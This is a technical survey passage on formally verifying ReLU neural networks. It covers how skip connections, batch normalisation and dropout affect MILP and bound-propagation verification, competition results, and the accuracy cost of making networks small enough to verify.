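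In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both lower bounds relied on the hypothesis, so they are now unproven, though they may still be true. The NP-completeness result and the result on random noise do not depend on it.

The refutation does not directly provide a faster verifier either. To use a faster 3-SAT algorithm, a verifier would have to translate the network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables. This translation can take many variables per neuron, and the larger formula may cancel the speedup.

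### Worst cases and trained networks

If P and NP differ, NP-completeness means that a class of networks contains hard cases, but it doesn't determine how common they are. In the construction of Sälzer and Lange, the two ReLUs for each variable are unstable, the inputs cover their whole range and the relaxation provides no information. A designer can try to avoid all three conditions through training and the choice of input ranges. This is how complete verifiers can settle most competition problems even though the general problem is NP-complete.

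Sälzer and Lange also prove that checking takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because a verifier can try every on/off pattern and solve a linear program for each. Only unstable neurons count towards this limit, so a network with ten of them has at most 1,024 patterns to try, however large the rest of it is.

The number of regions may be a better guide to difficulty than the number of neurons, but the practical evidence doesn't show which matters more. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues simplified trained networks by removing neurons that were almost always off, making neurons that were almost always on linear, and merging neurons that switched on and off together. In a chemical-plant design problem with three such networks, this cut computing time by 40–50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference. The method reduces both the number of regions and the number of binary variables,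 so either could explain the speedup.

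## Residual connections, batch normalisation and dropout

Deep image classifiers often contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Many also use batch normalisation, which rescales pre-activations, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Tjeng and colleagues point out that all three are linear once training has finished, so none of them adds a binary variable to a MILP. They can still affect solving time by changing the bounds and the trained weights.

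### The two paths of a residual block

A residual block computes y = x + F(x), where F is typically two convolutions with a ReLU between them. The path that carries x past F is called a skip connection. In a MILP, the addition is a single linear equation, so any binary variables come from the ReLUs.

However, the addition can loosen the bounds. For example, if y = x − ReLU(x) and x is between −1 and 1, the true range of y is −1 to 0, because y = x when x is negative and y = 0 otherwise. Interval arithmetic bounds x between −1 and 1 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, and subtracting these ranges gives −2 to 1. But y can't reach −2, because x would have to be −1 on one path and 1 on the other.

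A MILP excludes this because both paths share the variable x. With h for the ReLU's output, the encoding contains y = x − h along with the usual constraints on h. Even the LP relaxation gives the exact range here:

- h ≥ x gives y ≤ 0
- h ≤ (x + 1)/2 gives y ≥ (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1

The relaxation still allows wrong values within that range. At x = 0, for example, y can be as low as −0.5, although the true value is 0. This error comes from the triangle relaxation of the ReLU, not from the addition.

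Suppose a network has ten such blocks in a row. The first block's output is never positive, so the ReLUs in the other nine are always off. But interval arithmetic gives ranges of −2 to 1, −3 to 1, −4 to 1 and so on, which leaves all ten ReLUs unstable. Linear programs find the exact range after the first block, so the encoding needs only one binary variable.

Interval arithmetic loses precision when the two paths of a residual block, x and F(x), partly cancel. When both paths rise together, as in y = x + ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the computed interval of −1 to 2 is exact. In both cases, the width of the computed interval for y is the sum of the widths for x and F(x). A residual block therefore can never narrow an interval before the next activation, while a plain layer with small weights can.

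On the other hand, the skip path itself has no relaxation error. A plain ReLU layer can pass on a number of unknown sign as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but this takes two unstable neurons. With x between −1 and 1, the relaxation then allows an error of up to 0.5 in either direction at x = 0. (The layer could also use ReLU(x + 1) − 1, whose neuron is always on, but training need not find that solution.)

### How bound propagation merges the paths

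A bound-propagation verifier typically works backwards from the output. In the example, it starts with y = x − h, replaces h with a linear bound in x, and adds the coefficients of x from the two paths. It inserts the range of x only after this step, which preserves the cancellation between the paths. For the lower bound, it uses h ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and gets y ≥ 0.5x − 0.5, which is at least −1.

For the upper bound, the verifier has to choose a slope α between 0 and 1 for the line h ≥ αx. This gives y ≤ (1 − α)·x, which is at most 1 − α. A slope of 1 gives the exact bound, but a slope of 0 gives a bound of 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

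Other verifiers, including CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes, which express each value as a constant plus multiples of error terms that several values can share. Shared terms cancel when two paths meet. The standard zonotope for a ReLU encloses the function between two parallel lines, here 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −1 | 0 |
| Interval arithmetic | −2 | 1 |
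| Bound propagation, slope 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 0.5 |
| Bound propagation, slope 1 | −1 | 0 |
| LP relaxation | −1 | 0 |

Bound propagation loses precision because it uses one lower line per ReLU, while the LP uses both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x. In this example, tuning the slope removes the loss. A verifier also loses precision if it stops partway back through the network and treats the values there as independent. If it stops at both x and h, it loses the link between the paths, which stopping at x alone would keep. Methods that encode only the last few layers before a neuron, such as the one Zhao and colleagues tested on plain networks, would have the same problem if a skip connection started before those layers.

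Skip connections also limit the choice of tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier nnenum gained some support for them only in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a competition benchmark of lattice networks whose designer stacked parallel paths into ordinary layers with many zero weights, because many tools accept only fully connected networks.

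Another benchmark uses a skip connection to express the property being verified. The task is to prove that a controller's output stays close to a linear function of its four inputs, but the competition's file format could not express comparisons between outputs and inputs. The network therefore has a skip connection that copies the inputs to the output, and an added linear layer that makes the comparison. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems in 2025.

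### An early result on a large residual network

In the 2019 version of their study, Tjeng and colleagues verified a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs. It has nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by two fully connected layers. For pixel changes of up to 8/255, the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 test images. At the time, the network was several orders of magnitude larger than any MNIST classifier that a complete verifier had handled.

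Certified training explains much of this result, because it favours weights for which a relaxation is already tight. On average, 89% of the ReLUs were always on, 9% were always off and fewer than 2% were unstable, so the network was almost linear around each image. For 95% of images, Gurobi explored at most three nodes.

The timeouts are 0.31% of all images, but 73% of the images needed no proof because the network misclassified them even without any change. Among the rest, which the network classified correctly, about 1.1% timed out.

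The exact search also added little to existing results. A standard attack found counterexamples for 76.52% of all images, including the misclassified ones, and an earlier incomplete method had proved robustness for 21.48%. The complete verifier raised these figures to 77.29% and 22.40%.

This kind of stability may not extend far beyond the input changes used in training. Tjeng and colleagues examined a small MNIST network that had undergone certified training for pixel changes of up to 0.1. The number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the allowed change exceeded 0.102.

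### Residual networks in the verification competition

More recent verifiers handle deeper residual networks. Two of the competition's networks classify CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour images in 100 classes, and a third classifies TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each has eight residual blocks, 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and batch normalisation. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results with a limit of 100 seconds per problem.

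| Dataset and year | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2025 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, 2025 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100, 2026 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The benchmark's designers removed problems that basic bound propagation could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than those from a random sample of images. But training had used the same kind of bound, so these networks too were easier to verify than ordinary ones. The improvement from 129 to 160 problems on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect a different selection of images.

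In 2026, SuperSimple, the entry without branching, found all 33 counterexamples on the CIFAR-100 networks but produced no proofs. This suggests that α,β-CROWN's 127 proofs depended on its search or on stronger bounds, although SuperSimple's lack of a graphics processor may also explain the difference. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 158 problems, close to the winner's total.

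The tool NNV reported 190 proofs on the CIFAR-100 networks in 2025, more than α,β-CROWN, but no counterexamples. When the organisers allowed for small rounding differences in other tools' counterexamples, they judged 19 of NNV's proofs wrong.

Small residual networks can be much easier to verify. A benchmark of safety certificates for control systems uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Its properties cover the system's whole range of states rather than a small box around one point. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems in both years.

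None of these benchmarks includes the same network without skip connections, so the results do not show whether the connections make verification harder. *ResNet* (2025) trained an 18-layer network with and without them on CIFAR-10 but did not compare verification. The network with skip connections trained more stably and reached higher accuracy, and that difference in accuracy would complicate a comparison of solving times.

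Tjeng and colleagues also verified a plain convolutional CIFAR-10 network produced by certified training. It has 6,244 ReLUs, of which 371 were unstable on average, and verification took 22 seconds per image. The residual network took 15 seconds despite having 17 times as many ReLUs and five times as many unstable ones. But the plain network was verified against pixel changes only a quarter as large and classified far more images correctly, so the difference in time is weak evidence about the effect of skip connections.

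### Folding batch normalisation into the weights

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean m from each pre-activation x and divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale g and shift d:

g·(x − m)/√(v + c) + d

Here v is the variance and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, m and v come from the current batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. After training, they are fixed averages. With s = g/√(v + c), the formula becomes s·x + d − s·m, which is linear in x.

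A verifier can therefore fold the normalisation into the preceding layer. It multiplies each of the neuron's weights by s and replaces its constant b with s·(b − m) + d. For example, let x = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1. If m = 1.5, √(v + c) = 0.5, g = 1 and d = 0, then s = 2 and the folded neuron computes 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.

Folding removes a variable and an equation per neuron, but it doesn't change the bounds. In the example, x lies between 0 and 3, so the normalised value lies between −3 and 3 whether or not the verifier folds the layer.

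Some residual networks apply normalisation after the addition. The verifier can't rescale the sum itself in these networks, because the skip connection also carries it to the next block. Instead, the verifier can use s·x + d − s·m directly as the pre-activation in the next ReLU's constraints.

The normalisation affects which neurons are stable. Without it, the example's ReLU would always be on, because x is never negative. With it, the ReLU switches at x = 1.5, the middle of x's range. The shift causes this change, since multiplying by s scales both bounds equally and cannot make a stable neuron unstable. The rescaling by Plate and colleagues likewise left the number of stable neurons unchanged.

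Over the training data, the normalised values have mean d and standard deviation |g|. If d is close to 0, a neuron will usually be on for some examples and off for others, so it is unlikely to be stable over the whole input domain. It can still be stable near a particular image. For example, with x₁ within 0.05 of 0.9 and x₂ within 0.05 of 0.2, the normalised value stays between 1.9 and 2.5, so the ReLU is always on.

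A network without batch normalisation can learn the same weights and constants as the folded network, so any difference in their number of unstable neurons must come from training. Results from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks don't measure the size of this difference, because all of these networks use batch normalisation.

If a neuron barely varies in the training data, v is almost zero. With c at 0.00001, a common default, s is then about 316 times g. An input unlike the training data can therefore produce a very large value, and the bounds have to allow for it.

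In a binarised network, folding would turn whole-number sums into fractions, which the encoding with two constraints does not allow. The verifier can instead replace the normalisation with a threshold rounded to a whole number. For example, if s is positive and the normalised value reaches zero at x = 2.3, a whole number x turns the neuron on exactly when x ≥ 3. If s is negative, the neuron is on when x ≤ 2.

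Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, is harder to encode because it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input. A competition benchmark with two small image transformers uses batch normalisation instead. The attention layers still contain softmax and products. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the benchmark's 200 properties. The benchmark leaves out problems that were easy to prove and most of those with counterexamples.

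### Dropout and redundancy

Dropout sets the outputs of a random subset of neurons to zero at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. After training, no neurons are dropped, and the dropout layer either leaves its input unchanged or multiplies it by a constant. The encoding therefore has the same form as it would without dropout, although the trained weights differ.

Plate and colleagues measured the effect of dropout using networks that approximate the Peaks function, applying it to 10% or 20% of the hidden neurons. As in their other experiments, they then used Gurobi to minimise each network's output over its whole input domain. The table compares these networks with similar ones trained without dropout.

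| | 10% dropout | 20% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 4.1 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
| Distance between bounds | 12.8 times as wide | 15.4 times as wide |
| Share of stable neurons | 20 percentage points lower | 21 percentage points lower |
| Solving time | 5.8 times as long | 4.8 times as long |
| Problems solved, out of 240 | 146, compared with 217 | 152, compared with 217 |

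The solving times cover only problems that Gurobi solved both with and without dropout. They exclude problems that timed out only with dropout, so the full slowdown is probably larger.

Plate and colleagues explain the result by redundancy. Dropout can remove any neuron during a training step, so the network has to spread the same work over several neurons. Suppose one ReLU could bend a function of one input at zero. If three ReLUs do this instead, switching at slightly different points, the function has four linear pieces instead of two, and the encoding needs up to three binary variables instead of one.

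The extra linear regions may not be the main reason for the longer solving times. In the same study, the two weakest weight penalties changed the number of regions by less than 10% but cut solving time by 72% to 79%. They also narrowed the bounds and raised the share of stable neurons by 15 to 21 percentage points. Dropout widened the bounds and lowered the share of stable neurons, which could explain much of the slowdown it caused.

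The experiment covers only one function of two inputs, and the effect could be smaller when inputs stay close to a known point. Some networks with dropout are easy to verify. One competition benchmark uses convolutional networks with dropout to predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Its robustness problems change only 2 to 16 inputs at a time. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 of the benchmark's problems.

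## What the restrictions cost in accuracy

A network that a complete verifier can check quickly is often less accurate than the best network for the same data. Part of the gap can come from using fewer or smaller layers, part from leaving out layers that are hard to encode, and part from training the network to withstand small changes to its inputs. This training does not restrict the architecture, but the network must learn a harder task than classifying unchanged images.

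Published figures often mix these sources, because researchers who want a verifiable classifier tend to shrink it, simplify its layers and train it for robustness all at once. For example, Ladner and colleagues report CIFAR-10 accuracies of 59.8% and 62.2% for the two small image transformers in the verification competition, while classifiers trained only for accuracy have exceeded 95% on this dataset for years. The transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, and were trained adversarially. These figures don't show how much of the gap each change caused.

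### Shrinking a driving network

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest measurement of how much accuracy is lost through architecture alone. They removed or shrank some layers of a trained network, then used distillation to train the smaller network to match the original's output on each training image. They used no robustness training, so any remaining error comes from the smaller architecture or from imperfect imitation.

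The main example is DAVE-2, a network that steers a car using camera images of 100 × 100 pixels. It has 82,669 neurons, nearly all of them in its five convolutional layers. For each of ten test images, the verifier Neurify had to prove that the steering angle stays within 10 degrees of the recorded angle when every colour value can change by up to 2. On the original network, Neurify took about 20,000 seconds per image and left all ten cases undecided.

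Shriver and colleagues measure the accuracy of a smaller network by its mean squared error relative to the original. This is the average, over a set of images, of

(new network's angle − original network's angle)².

An error of zero means the two networks steer identically. If the angles are in radians, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical difference of about 5 degrees, and 0.062 to about 14 degrees.

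| Layers removed | Neurons | Error relative to the original | Result for the ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | all undecided, about 20,000 s each |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | all proved, under 3 hours each |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | six proved, four undecided |
| Three convolutional | 74,045 | 0.008 | all settled, about 5,000 s each |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | all proved, under 3 hours each |
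| All convolutional, one fully connected | 161 | 0.062 | about 30 s each |
| All convolutional, three fully connected | 11 | 0.062 | all proved within seconds |

Removing two fully connected layers eliminated only 1.5% of the neurons, but Neurify could then prove every property in less than a third of the time on average. Removing two convolutional layers eliminated more neurons but still left four properties undecided. The number of neurons was therefore a poor predictor of how hard a network was to verify, as in the earlier comparisons of depth and width.

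The error stayed at or below 0.008 in the networks that kept at least one convolutional layer. It rose to 0.062 in those that kept none, whether they had 11 neurons, 161 neurons, or all the fully connected layers. Without a convolutional layer, adding fully connected layers did not reduce the error. But a single convolutional layer adds about 55,000 neurons, so the experiment does not separate the effect of layer type from that of neuron count.

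Shriver and colleagues looked for a network with an error below 0.01 on which Neurify could settle every property within three hours. Three of the 16 smaller networks met both conditions. Neurify proved all ten properties of the 11-neuron network, but that network's error was too high. The properties cover only small boxes around ten images, so a network that satisfies them can still steer badly elsewhere.

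The smaller networks' errors are measured relative to the original network, which itself has a mean squared error of 0.008 against the recorded steering angles. Some of the smaller networks differ from the original by the same amount. If both errors were measured on the same images, such a network's error against the recorded angles could be anywhere from 0 to 0.032, depending on whether the two errors cancel or add up. The solving times are out of date, but the errors do not depend on the verifier.

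### Removing skip connections from a drone network

Shriver and colleagues also modified DroNet, a residual network with more than 475,000 neurons. It takes a 200 × 200 greyscale image and outputs a steering angle and the probability of a collision. They wanted to verify it with ERAN, whose DeepPoly bounds did not support residual blocks at the time. They removed the first convolutional layer, the max-pooling layer and two of the three residual blocks, and then the skip connection of the remaining block.

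The new, smaller network has a steering error of 0.020 and a collision accuracy of 97.9%. Against the recorded data, the original has a steering error of 0.021 and a collision accuracy of 98.3%. Shriver and colleagues present the new figures as relative to the original network, but their description of the method suggests a comparison with the recorded data. In that case, the smaller network is about as accurate as the original. If the figures are relative to the original network, the two networks disagree on 2.1% of the collision images, and the smaller network's accuracy against the recorded data could be as low as 96.2%.

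Either way, collision accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points, and the network was much smaller. The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from removing the skip connection, because it also removed the other layers. A fair test would remove only the connection.

ERAN took about ten minutes per property. It proved eight of the 20 and reported the other 12 as false, but some of those may still be true because its DeepPoly analysis is incomplete. The complete verifier Planet needed a much larger reduction, including shrinking the input from 200 × 200 to 10 × 10 pixels, and still settled only three of the 20 properties within the limit of 24 hours each.

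### Binary weights

Three traffic-sign classifiers in the competition give a rough idea of how much binary weights reduce accuracy. Their designers trained them on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. Two combine binary weights with batch normalisation, which adds a few real-valued parameters, while the third has only binary parameters.

| Image size | Binary parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy |
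|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% |

The fully binary network is about 14 percentage points less accurate than the 48 × 48 network, even though it has slightly more parameters. The missing batch normalisation may explain only part of the difference, because the fully binary network also receives less than half as many pixels and has a different arrangement of layers. These figures don't show the full loss of accuracy from binary weights, since none of the networks has ordinary weights throughout.

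### Training for robustness

The two small convolutional MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified have the same architecture, but the one with certified training has a test error of 1.89% and the one with adversarial training has a test error of 0.96%. Since their layers are the same in size and type, the training method probably explains the difference, although the adversarially trained network also had a penalty on the absolute values of its weights.

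Certified training lowered accuracy by 0.93 percentage points and made robustness much easier to prove, but it did not clearly make the network more robust. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, the verifier settled every image for the network with certified training and found that 4.38% were misclassified or had an adversarial example. For the other network, timeouts left this figure between 4.21% and 7.21%, so the more accurate network may be just as robust.

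Test errors on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. Tjeng and colleagues report 39.14% for a small convolutional network and 72.93% for a residual network with 17 times as many ReLUs. Certified training targeted pixel changes of up to 2/255 for the small network and 8/255 for the residual network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

The MNIST networks allow a better comparison because the same two architectures appear with different training targets. The last column of the table gives the number of images that the small network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed change.

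| Pixel change used in training | Test error, 4,804 ReLUs | Test error, 48,064 ReLUs | Error after the worst allowed change, 4,804 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 1.19% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | – | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 11.16% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | – | 48.98% |

Quadrupling the pixel change raised the small network's test error by 24 percentage points. Using ten times as many ReLUs lowered the error by 0.7 points at a pixel change of 0.1, but by only 0.24 points at 0.3. Robustness training therefore accounts for most of the accuracy lost at larger pixel changes.

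Part of this loss comes from the demand for robustness and would occur with any training method. If every pixel could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the digits apart. At 0.4, an attacker can reduce the contrast between black and white to a fifth of its original value, and a faster verifier would not remove the resulting loss of accuracy.

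### Recent robust image classifiers

A new benchmark in the 2026 competition gives more recent figures. It uses six convolutional networks trained by combining adversarial training and interval bounds. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. In the table, "proved robust" is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe within the allowed pixel change.

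| Dataset and pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

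These networks are far more accurate than Tjeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which reached 60.9% at 2/255 and 27.1% at 8/255. The share of images proved robust has also risen, from 49.8% to 66.0% at 2/255 and from 22.4% to 35.5% at 8/255. Better training has therefore reduced the loss of accuracy without reducing the number of proofs.

The remaining accuracy loss is large. The standard network is about 11 percentage points less accurate at 2/255, and 38 points less accurate at 8/255, than an ordinary classifier with 95% accuracy. Its smaller architecture may account for some of these gaps. Architecture does not explain the 26-point difference between the two standard networks, which share an architecture and a training method and differ mainly in the size of the pixel change they must withstand.

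Widening the network improved accuracy by 1.8 points at 2/255 and by less than a point in the other two cases, which could be chance. But at 2/255 it more than doubled the share of timeouts, and the share of images proved robust fell by almost six points. If all the undecided images are robust, the wide network is robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on at most 72.6%. The wide network could therefore be more robust as well as more accurate, even though the verifier could not prove it.

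In this case, keeping a network small enough to verify sacrifices at least 1.8 points of accuracy and perhaps some robustness. Verification also takes a lot of computing. At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts across the six networks add up to about 35 days.

### How large a network complete verifiers can handle

In 2026, the competition's winner settled 94% of the problems in the main track, but almost a third of those problems involve small text classifiers with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The next table shows the range of sizes.

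| Networks | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| Image generators with a discriminator | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
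| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

Parameter count alone is a misleading measure of what verifiers can do. The lattice networks and image generators have up to 68 million parameters but very few inputs. VGG-16, an image classifier, has thousands of times more inputs, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Limiting how many pixels can change is an alternative to shrinking the network, if a proof about a few pixels is useful.

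The residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters better indicate the current scale for robustness to changes in every pixel. These networks have not grown recently, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, reused the networks from the 2022 competition and kept only two of the four CIFAR-100 models. The competition as a whole grew from 25 benchmarks in 2025 (as counted by Kaulen and colleagues) to 30 in 2026.

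### Aircraft collision avoidance

Small networks lose less accuracy when the task has few inputs. In aircraft collision avoidance, the inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the output is one of a few instructions to the pilot, such as "turn left" or "climb". The ACAS X family of systems chooses the instruction with the highest score in a table computed in advance. The full tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even when made about 180 times smaller, the horizontal table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

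Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table. The best-known set consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Ten safety properties give 186 verification problems. The first attempts to solve them, in 2017, took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem. These networks are small because onboard memory is limited, so keeping them small enough to verify may not reduce accuracy any further.

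Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, measured how architecture affects accuracy on two simplified versions of the system. The horizontal version chooses turns and uses 40 networks with three inputs each. The vertical version chooses climbs and descents and uses nine networks with four inputs each. They varied the number of hidden layers from 2 to 7 and the units per layer from 25 to 200, and trained each configuration five times.

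Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units gave the best results. Adding layers made the typical result worse, while adding units improved results little and made them vary more between runs. The final horizontal networks have three hidden layers of 100 units and choose the correct instruction for 99.65% of the states in the table. The vertical ones have five hidden layers of 100 units and do so for 97.77%.

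Using ReLU did not reduce accuracy in this study. It gave fewer errors than leaky ReLU and than GELU, which a MILP cannot encode exactly. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits the sharp boundaries between instructions. This result may not hold for smoother tasks. The percentages also measure memorisation, because the researchers trained and tested the networks on the same complete list of states.

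The resulting system, called a Safety Net, guarantees the correct instruction for every state on the list by using a lookup table rather than an exact encoding. After training, a program runs the networks on every listed state and stores the states with wrong answers in the table, together with the correct instructions. In operation, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if the state is not there. The horizontal networks need about 7,500 entries and the vertical ones about 800,000.

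A less accurate network would be just as safe on the listed states, but it would need a larger lookup table. The horizontal system takes up 4.8 megabytes in total. The vertical one takes up 223 megabytes, more than 99% of which is the lookup table.

The guarantee covers states on a grid, but real aircraft can be anywhere between them. The system moves each state to the nearest grid point, and the study does not prove that the instruction stored there is right for the actual state. An exact encoding could cover a whole range of states at once. According to Christensen and colleagues, an earlier Safety Net study used formal verification this way. It divided a reduced version of the state space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove the network correct on each, first with DeepPoly and then with Reluplex and Planet. Any box without a proof went into the lookup table. The horizontal networks in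 the new study have 300 ReLUs and three inputs, so a complete verifier could probably check them the same way.

### Measured costs by restriction

The table collects the evidence on accuracy, including results from earlier sections. It also covers pruning and training penalties, two other ways to make solving easier, using error figures from Tjeng and colleagues and from Tsay.

| Restriction | Measured cost in accuracy | Strength of the evidence |
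|---|---|---|
| Fewer layers | On DAVE-2, an error of 0.003–0.008 relative to the original, or 0.062 without convolutions | Fair: no change in training for robustness, but only one driving task |
| No skip connections | On DroNet, at most about 2 points of collision accuracy | Weak: most other layers disappeared too |
| ReLU instead of GELU | None on collision-avoidance tables | Good for this task, but it tests memorisation |
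| Leaky ReLU with learned slopes | None reported | Fair: the training also included a penalty on relaxation error |
| Sparsemax instead of softmax | About 6.5% higher perplexity on OpenWebText | Fair: a direct replacement, but in one small language model |
| No max pooling | Not measured separately | None |
| Only binary parameters | 81.5% accuracy, compared with 95.3–96.5% with batch normalisation | Weak: image size and layers also differ |
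| Certified instead of adversarial training | On MNIST, 1.89% error compared with 0.96% | Fair: same architecture, but only one network had a weight penalty |
| Robustness to larger pixel changes | On MNIST, error rises from 1.89% to 26.13%; on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 83.5% to 57.2% | Strong: same architecture within each comparison |
| Narrower network | On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 1.8 points | Fair: same training method, but one pair of networks |
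| Pruning 80% of first-layer and 25% of second-layer weights | On MNIST, error rises from 4.18% to 4.22% | Weak: one network |
| Penalty on absolute weights, weakest setting | Squared error 4.5–33 times as large | Fair: repeated runs, but only simple test functions |
| Penalty on the width of bounds, weakest setting | None: squared error falls to 0.40–0.78 of its former value | Fair: the same test functions |
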